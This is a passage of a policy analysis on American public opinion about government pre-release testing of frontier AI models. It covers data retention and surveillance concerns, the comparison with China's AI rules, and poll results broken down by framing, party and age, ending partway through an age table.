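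Safety arrangements are more closely tied to user data after a model's release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all prompts and responses for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had barred it from keeping any. It wanted to use the records to detect jailbreaks and repeated abuse. According to Forrester, Anthropic says it does not train new models on these records, logs every time an employee looks at them, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

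Forrester also observes that the 30 days match the period in the June order, and calls "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" adjacent concepts. The match is misleading because the order's period concerns access to a model, while Anthropic's is how long it keeps users' conversations. Anthropic also announced its policy before it received the export directive. Still, keeping conversations makes surveillance easier in one respect, because the government can obtain stored records with a warrant or another legal demand, even if it never tests a model.

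The closest connection between testing and surveillance came from the deal that ended the export controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and "misuse patterns", and to show them its reports on threats before publishing them. Its public account doesn't specify whether these notices would include users' names and messages or only describe new methods of attack without identifying anyone.

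Limits on access can also lead companies to collect more personal data. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If the government again barred foreigners from a model, a developer that wanted to keep its American customers might have to ask all of them for identity documents.

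To reduce these risks, a testing agreement could prohibit evaluators from receiving customer data, and a law could require a court order before a company gives officials an identifiable conversation, except in emergencies. Companies could also publish how many users they report. Anthropic has already reduced some of the risk for businesses. With Fable 5.1, it began letting them store the monitored records in their own cloud accounts, The Stack reports, although its systems still check the records for misuse. Individual subscribers did not get this option.

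Most of the surveillance that civil-liberties groups warn about would not depend on testing. Guariglia argues that the cost of following people used to protect their privacy, and that AI removes much of that cost. A language model could infer that someone belongs to a particular mosque from the websites they visit and their phone's location. Agencies can buy such data from brokers, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA compel companies to hand over messages. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under earlier court approvals, according to Just Security.

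An agency could analyse all this data with a model already on sale, so ending pre-release tests would do little to prevent it. The EFF instead proposes controls on the data. It wants Congress to reform Section 702 and pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed that bill in 2024 by 219 to 199.

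### The comparison with China

Critics of government review often compare it with China's compulsory registration and security assessment of public AI services. Loesel argues that this system gradually became a licensing regime. He writes that the Chinese government can now decide which AI products its citizens may use and whether their output fits "core socialist values". He fears that an American agency might at first ask for protection against cyberweapons but eventually ask a company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy".

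The comparison is weakest on censorship. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold core socialist values, so political control was part of them from the start, whereas the June order covers hacking ability. The nearest American equivalent is an order Trump signed in July 2025 that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". Companies can still sell everyone else models that fail those standards.

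Officials' language could still give critics reason to worry. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He may have meant only its security, but a test of whether a model serves American interests could cover its political answers, unlike a test of whether it can break into a power company's network.

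The comparison with China works better as a warning about officials' leverage over companies. In both countries, a company that expects to need an official's goodwill for its next model has a reason to agree to requests that the law doesn't require it to meet. In June, American officials held back two companies' models without publishing the standard they were applying. American companies have much stronger remedies than Chinese companies, including independent courts and a free press, and a judge ruled for Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. But a lawsuit may take months, and a company losing sales every day may prefer to settle.

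RUSI contrasts the June order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials evaluate models but sets out their powers in a published law. A country can therefore test models without copying China if its legislature defines what officials may ask for.

### Polls and online comments

None of the main polls on AI testing appears to have asked whether people fear it would lead to surveillance. The nearest figures are the shares who oppose testing for any reason, such as the 13 percent of Republican voters who opposed federal testing in the May poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation. These figures don't measure fear of surveillance, because some opponents may have been thinking of cost or competition with China, and some people who worry about surveillance may have supported testing anyway.

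The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* suggests that an authoritarian-minded government could use a pause before release to make models present its own version of the world. In *The State has entered the Model Loop*, the blogger peteridah worries that the state now has a say in who may use the best models. The post describes the June order as "requiring federal review", although the review is voluntary. A poll respondent who made the same mistake might oppose the order because of a power it does not grant.

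Such posts, even in large numbers, cannot show how common these fears are. People who feel strongly are more likely to write, one person can post many times, and a website's readers may share its politics.

A pollster could measure the fear of surveillance with a split sample. Half the respondents would answer a plain question about government testing before release. The other half would first read that evaluators use their own questions and do not see users' conversations. If support were clearly higher in the second half, some of the opposition probably came from people who thought testing involved reading their chats. The pollster should also ask separately about political favouritism and early use by spy agencies, because a promise not to read conversations would not reassure someone who fears either.

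## Whether support survives costs and counterarguments

In several of the main polls, most respondents support testing even when presented with objections that it slows innovation, helps China or gives officials too much control. The size of the majority depends on the question, and respondents usually read only vague descriptions of the costs. The main polls do not measure fear of surveillance, another objection to testing.

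### The AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Trump had signed his testing order the week before, and the export controls on Anthropic's models came the day after the survey ended. AIPI used opt-in panels, weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

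Some questions presented the objections as an argument from critics, which respondents read alongside one from supporters before saying whether they supported the proposal. Others presented them through a choice between two policies. The table uses data from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full question wording. The last column shows support divided by opposition.

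| Proposal | Objection or alternative | For (%) | Against (%) | Not sure (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national security risks | Too much influence over companies, slower American AI development | 59 | 23 | 18 | 2.6 |
| Formal review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, official control over which products reach the public | 65 | 19 | 15 | 3.4 |
| A law requiring companies to test before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71 | 13 | 16 | 5.5 |
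| Required review | Voluntary review | 65 | 22 | 14 | 3.0 |
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63 | 17 | 19 | 3.7 |
| Mandatory safety standards | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66 | 21 | 13 | 3.1 |

Supporters outnumber opponents by at least 2.6 to 1 in every row. All the ratios are far below the 20 to 1 in the Institute for Family Studies headline, but ratios exaggerate differences when few people are opposed. If 10 percent rather than 8 percent had chosen no regulation over standards, the ratio would have dropped from 9.8 to 7.8 with no change in support.

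The "not sure" option also makes support look weaker here than in some other polls. Among people who gave an opinion, 72 percent supported national security testing, 77 percent supported formal review and 85 percent supported the testing law. A week later, Verasight asked about similar policies without stating objections and apparently without a "not sure" option, and found 80 to 89 percent support. The counterarguments may therefore have lowered support by only a few points, although the two firms used different samples and asked about different proposals.

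### What the differences between questions can show

The testing law got 12 points more support than national security testing. With this sample, chance could explain a gap of about 8 points at most, so something about the questions probably mattered. It is tempting to conclude that voters like testing better when it is compulsory. But the two questions differ in several other ways:

- Government experts do the testing in one, while companies do it in the other.
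- One describes work that the federal government already does with companies, and the other a bill in Congress.
- One names cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and the other refers more loosely to AI that "bad actors" could weaponise.
- One was the first question about AI in the survey, and the other came twenty questions later.

Any of these could have produced the gap, alone or together. Some respondents may have opposed the existing tests because they distrust the administration running them, and others may have liked the bill because companies would do the work. The warning about "too much influence" does not explain why national security testing had the least support, since 65 percent supported formal review even after reading a harsher warning that it could give officials control over which products reach the public.

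The three choices among standards, a ban and no regulation are easier to compare because AIPI described each policy in almost the same words every time. The ban would stop companies from building more powerful AI until research proved it safe. It got 63 percent against no regulation but only 21 percent against standards, so at least 42 percent of voters chose it over no regulation but not over standards. Most of its support seems to come from people who dislike having no rules and would choose any alternative offered. AIPI found the same pattern for a local ban on new data centres, which got 57 percent support when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules and 38 percent when the alternative included safeguards.

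The 78 percent who chose standards over no regulation are the survey's largest share in favor of oversight, but this figure is one of the least useful for judging support for government testing. The standards option requires companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks, but does not mention government tests or review before release. The alternative would make users, not developers, responsible for all illegal activity. Few serious opponents of testing want that, and David Sacks, for instance, wants product liability to apply to developers. The result shows that very few voters would exempt developers from all responsibility.

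An earlier version of the question included the option of safety standards plus approval by a government board before release. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73 percent chose this option, 7 percent chose no regulation and 20 percent were unsure. Including the power to block releases barely changed the result, which again suggests that people were mainly rejecting the alternative of no regulation.

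The choice between required and voluntary review is closest to the actual policy dispute. In both options, the federal government would test the most advanced models before release, and the only difference is whether companies may decline. Voters preferred required review by 65 to 22 percent, which is good evidence that most voters who have to choose would go further than Trump's order. But the question includes no cost for either option. Only 50 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review, according to the AI Policy Institute.

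### Problems with the survey

AIPI describes its research as independent, but it works alongside people who campaign for AI laws. Its press release *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Mark Beall, who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, as saying that "our polling" showed that "we need AI legislation now". Working with campaigners gives AIPI a reason to choose questions that make regulation look popular.

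Sponsors on the other side have the same freedom. TechNet's *76% of Voters Prefer a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) presents a poll for an association of technology executives that objects to the growing number of state AI laws. In AIPI's survey, only 16 percent would bar states from regulating AI. Both results can be true, because half of AIPI's respondents would let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law, and many of them presumably want Congress to pass one.

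AIPI's forced choices did not pair each option with its strongest objection, although AIPI says they did. The question on required review contains no objections, and the question on safety standards sets them against "no regulation," a weak alternative. A stronger test would have offered liability for developers, or voluntary government testing with published results.

The order of the questions may also have raised support. If respondents saw them in the published order, they had read five questions that mentioned bioweapons before reaching the one on the testing law. They had also been asked whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. This statement combines a factual claim with a demand, and 84 percent agreed. But order cannot explain everything, because support fell to 64 percent on the next question,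 about giving CAISI a permanent basis in law.

One question was out of date. It described some White House officials as "considering an executive order" to create a more formal review process, but Trump had signed an order on testing eight days before the survey began. Respondents who knew about the signed order may have wondered whether the question referred to a second, stricter one.

The most misleading claim is a chart heading in AIPI's report, which says that among Republicans "every oversight measure tested clears 65%". In the toplines, 62 percent of Republicans preferred required review and 61 percent preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, but the chart omits both results. It also omits national security testing, which got exactly 65 percent. Shared safety standards with other countries got 49 percent. The chart does include export controls and whistleblower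 protections, which are popular but have little to do with testing. The sample had only about 339 Republicans, so the margin of error is roughly 7 points after allowing for weighting, and a cutoff at 65 percent means little.

AIPI also says it used split samples to test the effect of wording. The published toplines do not mark any policy question as asked of only part of the sample, so readers cannot use them to separate the effects of wording and question order. In 2023 AIPI had the polling firm YouGov repeat some of its questions word for word, and the results were close. That is reassuring about AIPI's panel, but it does not show whether the questions were slanted, because both firms used the same wording.

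These problems make the exact percentages unreliable. They cast less doubt on the finding that most voters want some government oversight, because pollsters who aren't supporting a campaign have found similar majorities.

### The University of Maryland's test of arguments

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a 2025 University of Maryland survey that gave respondents much more to consider before they answered. They received a briefing on AI, read a proposal for testing AI programs before use, rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, and then gave a final verdict. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text.

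| Argument | Convincing (%) | Very convincing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **For testing** | | |
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with drugs | 83 | 39 |
| Companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84 | 40 |
| AI programs have already made damaging errors | 84 | 47 |
| Companies use AI to exploit customers | 82 | 45 |
| AI programs are often biased | 77 | 33 |
| **Against testing** | | |
| Excessive caution will hurt innovation | 60 | 20 |
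| Industry can test faster than government | 64 | 22 |
| Existing laws already make companies liable | 62 | 20 |
| Companies that harm customers will lose them | 59 | 19 |
| Bureaucrats could insert their own bias into the tests | 69 | 25 |

In the end, 79 percent of respondents favoured the proposal and 20 percent opposed it, even though a majority found each objection at least somewhat convincing. The warning about bureaucrats convinced the most people, at 69 percent. Because 69 percent and 79 percent add up to 148 percent, at least 48 percent of respondents must have both found that warning convincing and favoured testing. Many people evidently accept that officials might abuse a test and still think it is worth having.

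Supporters' arguments had better material than opponents', however. They included real cases, such as a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Opponents' arguments had no comparable stories of regulation delaying a useful product or ruining a company. The briefing also introduced testing by comparing it with the testing of new drugs.

The survey cannot show how much the arguments changed anyone's mind, because everyone read all ten and nobody gave a view on the proposal beforehand. The Program for Public Consultation's survey of February 2026, in which 78 percent favoured a similar test, offers a rough comparison. According to the programme's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the 2026 questions came from earlier surveys that had included briefings and arguments, which suggests that the 2026 respondents got a shorter version. If so, the arguments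 on the two sides roughly cancelled out. The programme also chose questions that had already won support in both parties, so the many bipartisan majorities it announced in 2026 were to be expected.

Some of the support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70 percent rated the proposal above 5. At least 9 percent of respondents therefore favoured a policy they rated as no better than tolerable. Almost nobody is recorded as having no opinion, so people who were unsure probably had to pick a side.

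The sample was 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels, and the response rate was 7.9 percent. People willing to spend 20 minutes reading about AI policy may be more interested in it than others of the same age and education. Support has been stable, however. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that it was 81 percent in 2024.

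A greater limitation is that the proposal, like the 2026 version, concerns programs that make decisions about people, not frontier models as such. The briefing mentioned that criminals might use AI to take down energy grids and that people might lose control of advanced systems, but it called some of these concerns "long term or hypothetical" and set them aside for later. Respondents were thinking about unfair decisions by software already in use. The proposal also allowed an independent organisation to run the tests, although the programme's summary calls them a government test. The proposal did include the power to block programs that failed from going into general use.

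The survey is therefore good evidence that people can still support testing after hearing the case against it. It is less certain how they would respond to arguments specific to frontier models, such as the risk that attackers will use Chinese models instead.

### Questions that put a price on safety

Several pollsters have asked people whether they would give up speed for safety. Gallup found that 80 percent of Americans would accept slower development to keep rules on AI safety and data security. In the Demand Progress survey, only 54 percent preferred more government oversight if it meant slower progress. Both questions mention slower development, so that alone does not explain the gap. Part of the gap may arise because "safety and data security" are more attractive than "government oversight".

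These questions usually present losing ground to China as the downside. Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February, and its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that voters choose rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. It is easy to agree with being "careful," and the careful option did not include China getting ahead as a result. The Change Research wording is a better test because it attaches the possible loss to the safer choice.

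The AIPI question closest to this issue asked voters to choose between reviewing models for serious risks and avoiding new review requirements so that American companies could develop AI quickly. Voters chose review by 69 to 19 percent, after being reminded that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors.

*Proceed with Caution*, by the centre-left think tank Third Way, reports that voters would sacrifice some speed and innovation for safety but are "not ready to freeze innovation entirely". This fits AIPI's finding that most people prefer standards to a ban.

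"Slower" development could mean a delay of a few weeks or several years, and few voters can judge how losing the lead to China would affect them. Their willingness to accept such vaguely described drawbacks is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a specific one.

Survey questions that each mention only one side of an issue can produce majority support for both sides. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports that 72 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI, and the same share were concerned about government regulation. FIRE, which campaigns for free expression, could have emphasized either figure.

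### Evidence from randomised experiments

Experiments can separate influences that AIPI's questions combine. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. To estimate the effect of each feature, the researchers randomly and independently varied whether a proposal aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally.

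Safety had the largest effect. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals with a safety aim 12 percentage points more often than those with an innovation aim. Giving control to government rather than companies made only about a quarter as much difference. Each respondent saw the features in a random order, so the safety result is unlikely to come from people favouring whatever they read first.

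The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same aim and respondents could not choose between safety and innovation. If the gap came entirely from the other 57 percent, it was about 21 points in those pairs (12 ÷ 0.57), which means respondents chose safety over innovation about 61 percent of the time. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than in the Fox News poll, where 8 in 10 wanted a careful approach. Americans preferred safety more strongly than people in most of the other countries, which may explain some of the difference. Some of it probably also comes from the more neutral wording, which described both benefits and risks of AI before each set of choices and used parallel phrases for the two aims.

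The experiment did not test whether support for safety changes as its drawbacks grow. Respondents who chose a safety proposal gave up one that promoted innovation, but they read nothing about higher costs or late releases. None of the proposals mentioned testing either. The preference for safety was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so it might well extend to frontier models.

Information about AI's benefits can reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned messages about AI's environmental effects to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. Environmental effects are a very different subject from cyberattacks, but the result shows that opinion can respond to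 arguments about AI's benefits, which polls on testing usually leave out. Most of these polls mention critics' fear of slower innovation without describing what faster innovation might bring.

The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk from AI increased concern about catastrophe. That finding makes it more likely that AIPI's repeated references to bioweapons and loss of control influenced later answers.

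The registry entry for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 1,500 people, about 250 in each main group. With groups that small, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 9 percentage points between two groups on a yes-or-no question, so the experiment might miss smaller effects.

A simple experiment could measure how delay affects support for testing. A pollster could ask everyone about required government review of frontier models, but tell one group that it would delay new models by two weeks, another by three months and a third by a year. A fourth group would read nothing about delay. If support stayed high at three months but fell sharply at a year, legislators would know roughly how much delay the public would accept. The pollster could also vary the benefit, for instance by telling some respondents that reviewers usually find a serious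 flaw and others that they rarely do.

### How much people care

Support for testing may have little political effect if people rarely think about it, and many Americans seem not to have formed a view on how oversight should work. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults through RAND's American Life Panel in spring 2025. On a ten-point scale, 48 percent gave the highest rating to the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion, though some respondents may have distrusted every option.

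The dangers that government evaluators study may also do little to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. Human extinction also came last in a randomised trial by Social Change Lab with 3,467 British adults. It scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harm, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. People may still support testing for catastrophic risks when a pollster asks, but not care enough to contact their representative.

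How urgent AI seems in a poll can depend on whether respondents have to choose it over other issues. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40 percent of voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A voter could say the same about many other problems. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, so choosing AI means leaving out another issue.

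*Views of AI and data centers* reports that only 7 percent of Navigator's respondents picked AI in December 2025, the same month as Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025). Navigator Research reports that this share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance could explain changes of about 3 points, so the 14-point increase is real. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose only from 60 to 66 percent. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from people who already wanted regulation and came to care more about it.

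AI is now about as high a priority as crime or taxes, but far below inflation and the cost of living (61 percent), jobs and the economy (44 percent) and health care (41 percent). People who pick AI may not be thinking of the risks that CAISI tests for. When Navigator asked for people's two greatest concerns about AI, 44 percent chose safety and security, 35 percent chose the economy, and 35 percent chose effects on society such as fake content. If people who prioritise AI have the same concerns as everyone else, about 9 percent of Americans both put AI among their top five issues and name safety and security as a main concern about it. The share who would make testing a priority is probably smaller, because the safety and security category also includes scams, which have little to do with national security testing.

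## Whether support depends on which party governs

Public support for government testing seems to depend more on the policy than on which administration proposes it. Large majorities of both parties' voters support testing under Trump, although hardly any Democrats approve of him. Telling respondents who proposed the policy may still change support by several points, but none of the main polls isolates that effect.

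### The Institute for Family Studies poll

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, polled 1,000 Americans with YouGov on 7 May 2026, the day after Kevin Hassett compared AI testing to drug approval. In the results, published as *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, 82 percent of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4 percent opposed it and 14 percent were neutral.

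The institute expected people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 to be less supportive because the proposal came from Trump's White House. Support was lower among Harris voters, at 79 percent compared with 90 percent of Trump voters, but only 5 percent of Harris voters and 3 percent of Trump voters were opposed. Most of the 11-point gap comes from neutral answers, which about 16 percent of Harris voters and 7 percent of Trump voters gave. If Trump's involvement reduced support among Harris voters, it mostly made them neutral rather than opposed.

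Two other questions left out the White House and named a specific purpose for testing. Eighty-eight percent of voters wanted tests for national security, and 87 percent wanted tests for effects on children and families. The gap between Trump and Harris voters closed. This fits the idea that mentioning the White House had discouraged some Harris voters, but naming a purpose may also have won over people who were neutral about "safety" in general.

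The institute also listed 11 possible harms in random order, including harm to mental health and to the elderly, and strong majorities wanted tests for every one. Because respondents didn't have to choose among them, the results show that few people would turn down tests for either family well-being or national security, but not that voters value the first as highly as the second. Trump's June order covers only hacking ability, so the results also suggest that some of the support is for tests the government has not promised.

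### Party differences in the AI Policy Institute survey

In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about several kinds of oversight. The table gives the percentage in favour by party, from the institute's toplines, and by 2024 vote, from its *AI Crosstabs* (2026).

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government's existing national security tests | 56 | 65 | 60 | 61 |
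| A formal review that White House officials were considering | 64 | 66 | 68 | 64 |
| A bill in Congress requiring companies to test | 72 | 72 | 74 | 71 |
| A law giving CAISI a permanent basis | 67 | 66 | 67 | 64 |
| Required rather than voluntary review | 70 | 62 | 71 | 59 |
| Review like that for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | 76 | 64 | 77 | 61 |

Every proposal has majority support in all four groups. Harris voters provide the best evidence that this support does not come from loyalty to the administration. Only 3 percent of them approved of Trump's performance as president, but 60 percent supported the tests his administration was running.

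The differences between the parties look at first like an effect of the sponsor. Republicans lead by 9 points on tests run by a Republican administration, the parties are level on a bill in Congress, and Democrats lead by 8 points on making review compulsory, which Trump had just declined to do. But several details count against that explanation:

- The question about a formal review mentioned the White House explicitly, yet Republicans led by only 2 points.
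- The Republican lead on existing tests disappears when the comparison is by 2024 vote, partly because about a quarter of each candidate's voters call themselves independents.
- The question on existing tests was about national security, and Republicans were also keener on export controls against adversaries, by 72 to 61 percent.
- That question came directly after two that asked respondents to rate Joe Biden and Donald Trump. If people saw the questions in the published order, they had party politics in mind when they reached it.

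The Democratic lead on required review may simply reflect the parties' usual disagreement about regulating business. Democrats also led by 12 points when the alternative was light-touch oversight. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, which could produce a gap of about 10 points between Democrats and Republicans in a sample this size, after allowing for weighting.

Democrats and Republicans largely agree on testing, but they disagree more about how far the government should go when the alternative is to leave companies alone. In the AI Policy Institute's topline poll results, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, a gap of 17 points. The gap on drug-style review was 12 points. The institute's report calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives the widest as 11 points, on export controls, but both of these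 gaps are wider.

### How to measure the effect of the sponsor

Polls taken under different presidents provide a rough check. In June 2024, under Biden, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans favoured a "careful controlled approach" to AI, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. The University of Maryland's surveys found almost the same support for testing AI programs in 2024 as in 2025, under Trump. But total support could have stayed steady even if it fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans.

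Trump's name does not seem to have greatly increased support among Republicans. The May poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation attributed the testing plan to him. Two weeks later, a Future of Life Institute poll found about the same level of Republican support with a question that, according to Kahn, does not mention him. The polls differed in wording and sample, so this comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

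A poll on another AI policy shows how hard it is to tell, without a comparison group, whether a policy's sponsor affects support for it. In December 2025, Demand Progress (2025) told Democrats that a bill to block state AI laws came mainly from "Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress", and 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. Trump's name may have increased opposition, but the Institute for Family Studies had repeatedly found that voters in both parties disliked the idea. Every Democrat who answered the question read his name, so the poll cannot show how many would have opposed the bill without seeing it.

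A pollster could test whether support depends on party with a split sample, describing the same required government review to everyone and randomly varying only its sponsor. A third of respondents would read that President Trump had proposed the review, a third that Democratic leaders in Congress had, and a third would see no sponsor named. If Democrats supported Trump's version less than the unsponsored one, the difference would measure how much his sponsorship reduced their support. The same comparison among Republicans would measure the effect of Democratic sponsorship. The question should come before any about Trump or the parties.

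To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point effect within one party, the pollster would need about 500 members of that party for each version, or roughly 3,100 Democrats and Republicans in total. With independents included, the sample would need about 4,500 voters, and more to allow for weighting. If the AI Policy Institute had divided its 1,007 respondents this way, it could have reliably detected only effects of about 17 points or more.

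The result would soon be useful because Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), are now the most likely sponsors of a testing bill. If the White House's name caused the whole 11-point gap in the Institute for Family Studies poll, and Republicans reacted the same way to a Democratic bill, their support for a testing law would fall from 72 to 61 percent, still a clear majority. It might fall further if Trump campaigned against the bill, so the pollster could add a version that says he opposes it.

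### Approval of Trump's handling of AI

Trump's handling of AI is far less popular than testing. In a November Reuters/Ipsos poll, 26 percent of registered voters approved of how he has handled AI and 56 percent disapproved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of this probably reflects opinions of Trump in general. Ipsos (2026) found that 36 percent of registered voters approved of his overall performance that month and 63 percent disapproved. Almost a fifth of voters expressed no opinion on his handling of AI. Among the rest, 32 percent approved, not much below his overall approval of 36 percent.

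His rating on AI got worse during the year. In September, 57 percent of Americans said he had handled AI poorly, up 7 points from March, and 23 percent said he had handled it well, according to the UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

Many people who disapprove seem to want more oversight than Trump has offered. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes an October Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters wanted new regulations and thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters, 76 percent prioritized safety over innovation, but only 13 percent thought Trump did.

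In that survey, Democrats and Republicans also differed more over the president than over the policy. Safety was the priority for 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans, a gap of 7 points. Only 4 percent of Democrats approved of Trump's AI policy, compared with 40 percent of Republicans, a gap of 36 points. The gap fell in between, at 24 points, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. That question combines the two subjects, because a Democrat could say yes to criticise Trump, to ask for more rules, or both.

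Democrats have only a small lead over Republicans in trust on AI, despite Trump's poor rating on the issue, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Many people are unsure or trust neither party.

### The division among Republicans

In *Trump and AI*, 42 percent of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, although 77 percent approved of his performance as president. Their uncertainty is understandable because prominent people on the right have been giving them opposite advice.

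*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses the term "Tech Right" for technology investors and executives who want the government to intervene less and believe that regulation protects established companies and helps China. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that supports candidates of both parties. David Sacks holds similar views, and in May he helped persuade Trump to postpone his testing order.

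Populists on the right want mandatory testing. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, was among more than 60 Trump allies who signed the letter Humans First organised that month. The signatories feared that "unelected elites" could gain undue control over AI, according to the Washington Examiner. Kahn adds that many religious Christians see the technology as a kind of "false god". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has been making a "populist push" against Trump's hands-off approach, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Janssen's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (2026) describes how some populists have found common ground with the left.

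Republican voters are much closer to the populists than to the investors on testing. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 87 percent would let the government block a model that threatened national security. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that only 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the government to leave AI to the market, while about three quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles. However, broad principles need not include testing, and 24 percent of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute survey preferred voluntary review. The investors' position therefore has more support if it includes voluntary testing.

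Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republican voters to choose between statements by two members of Trump's circle. Seventy-one percent chose Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "We're going to make sure that things stay safe", and 12 percent chose David Sacks's "We've got to let the private sector cook". The result shows that Sacks's slogan is unpopular, but Bessent's contains no policy and hardly anyone would disagree with it.

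Republican voters' preferences have had limited influence on Trump. He signed a voluntary order in June, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. That same month, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described his approach as "all gas, no brakes". The investors have direct access to him and money to spend on campaigns. Gage counts $27.9 million in midterm spending by the Tech Right's groups and does not list right-wing populists among the heavy spenders. Groups on the other side spent $44.4 million, but Gage attributes that to AI safety organisations and a separate populist faction.

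### Younger voters

Age divides people on testing more than party does. The table shows the percentage in favour by age in the AI Policy Institute survey.

| Proposal | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing national security tests | 51 | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| Formal review before release | 44 | 69 | 66 | 74 |
| Required rather than voluntary review | 50 | 62 | 67 | 74 |
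| A bill requiring companies to test | 46 | 72 | 76 | 83 |
| A law giving CAISI a permanent basis | 41 | 61 | 65 | 78 |

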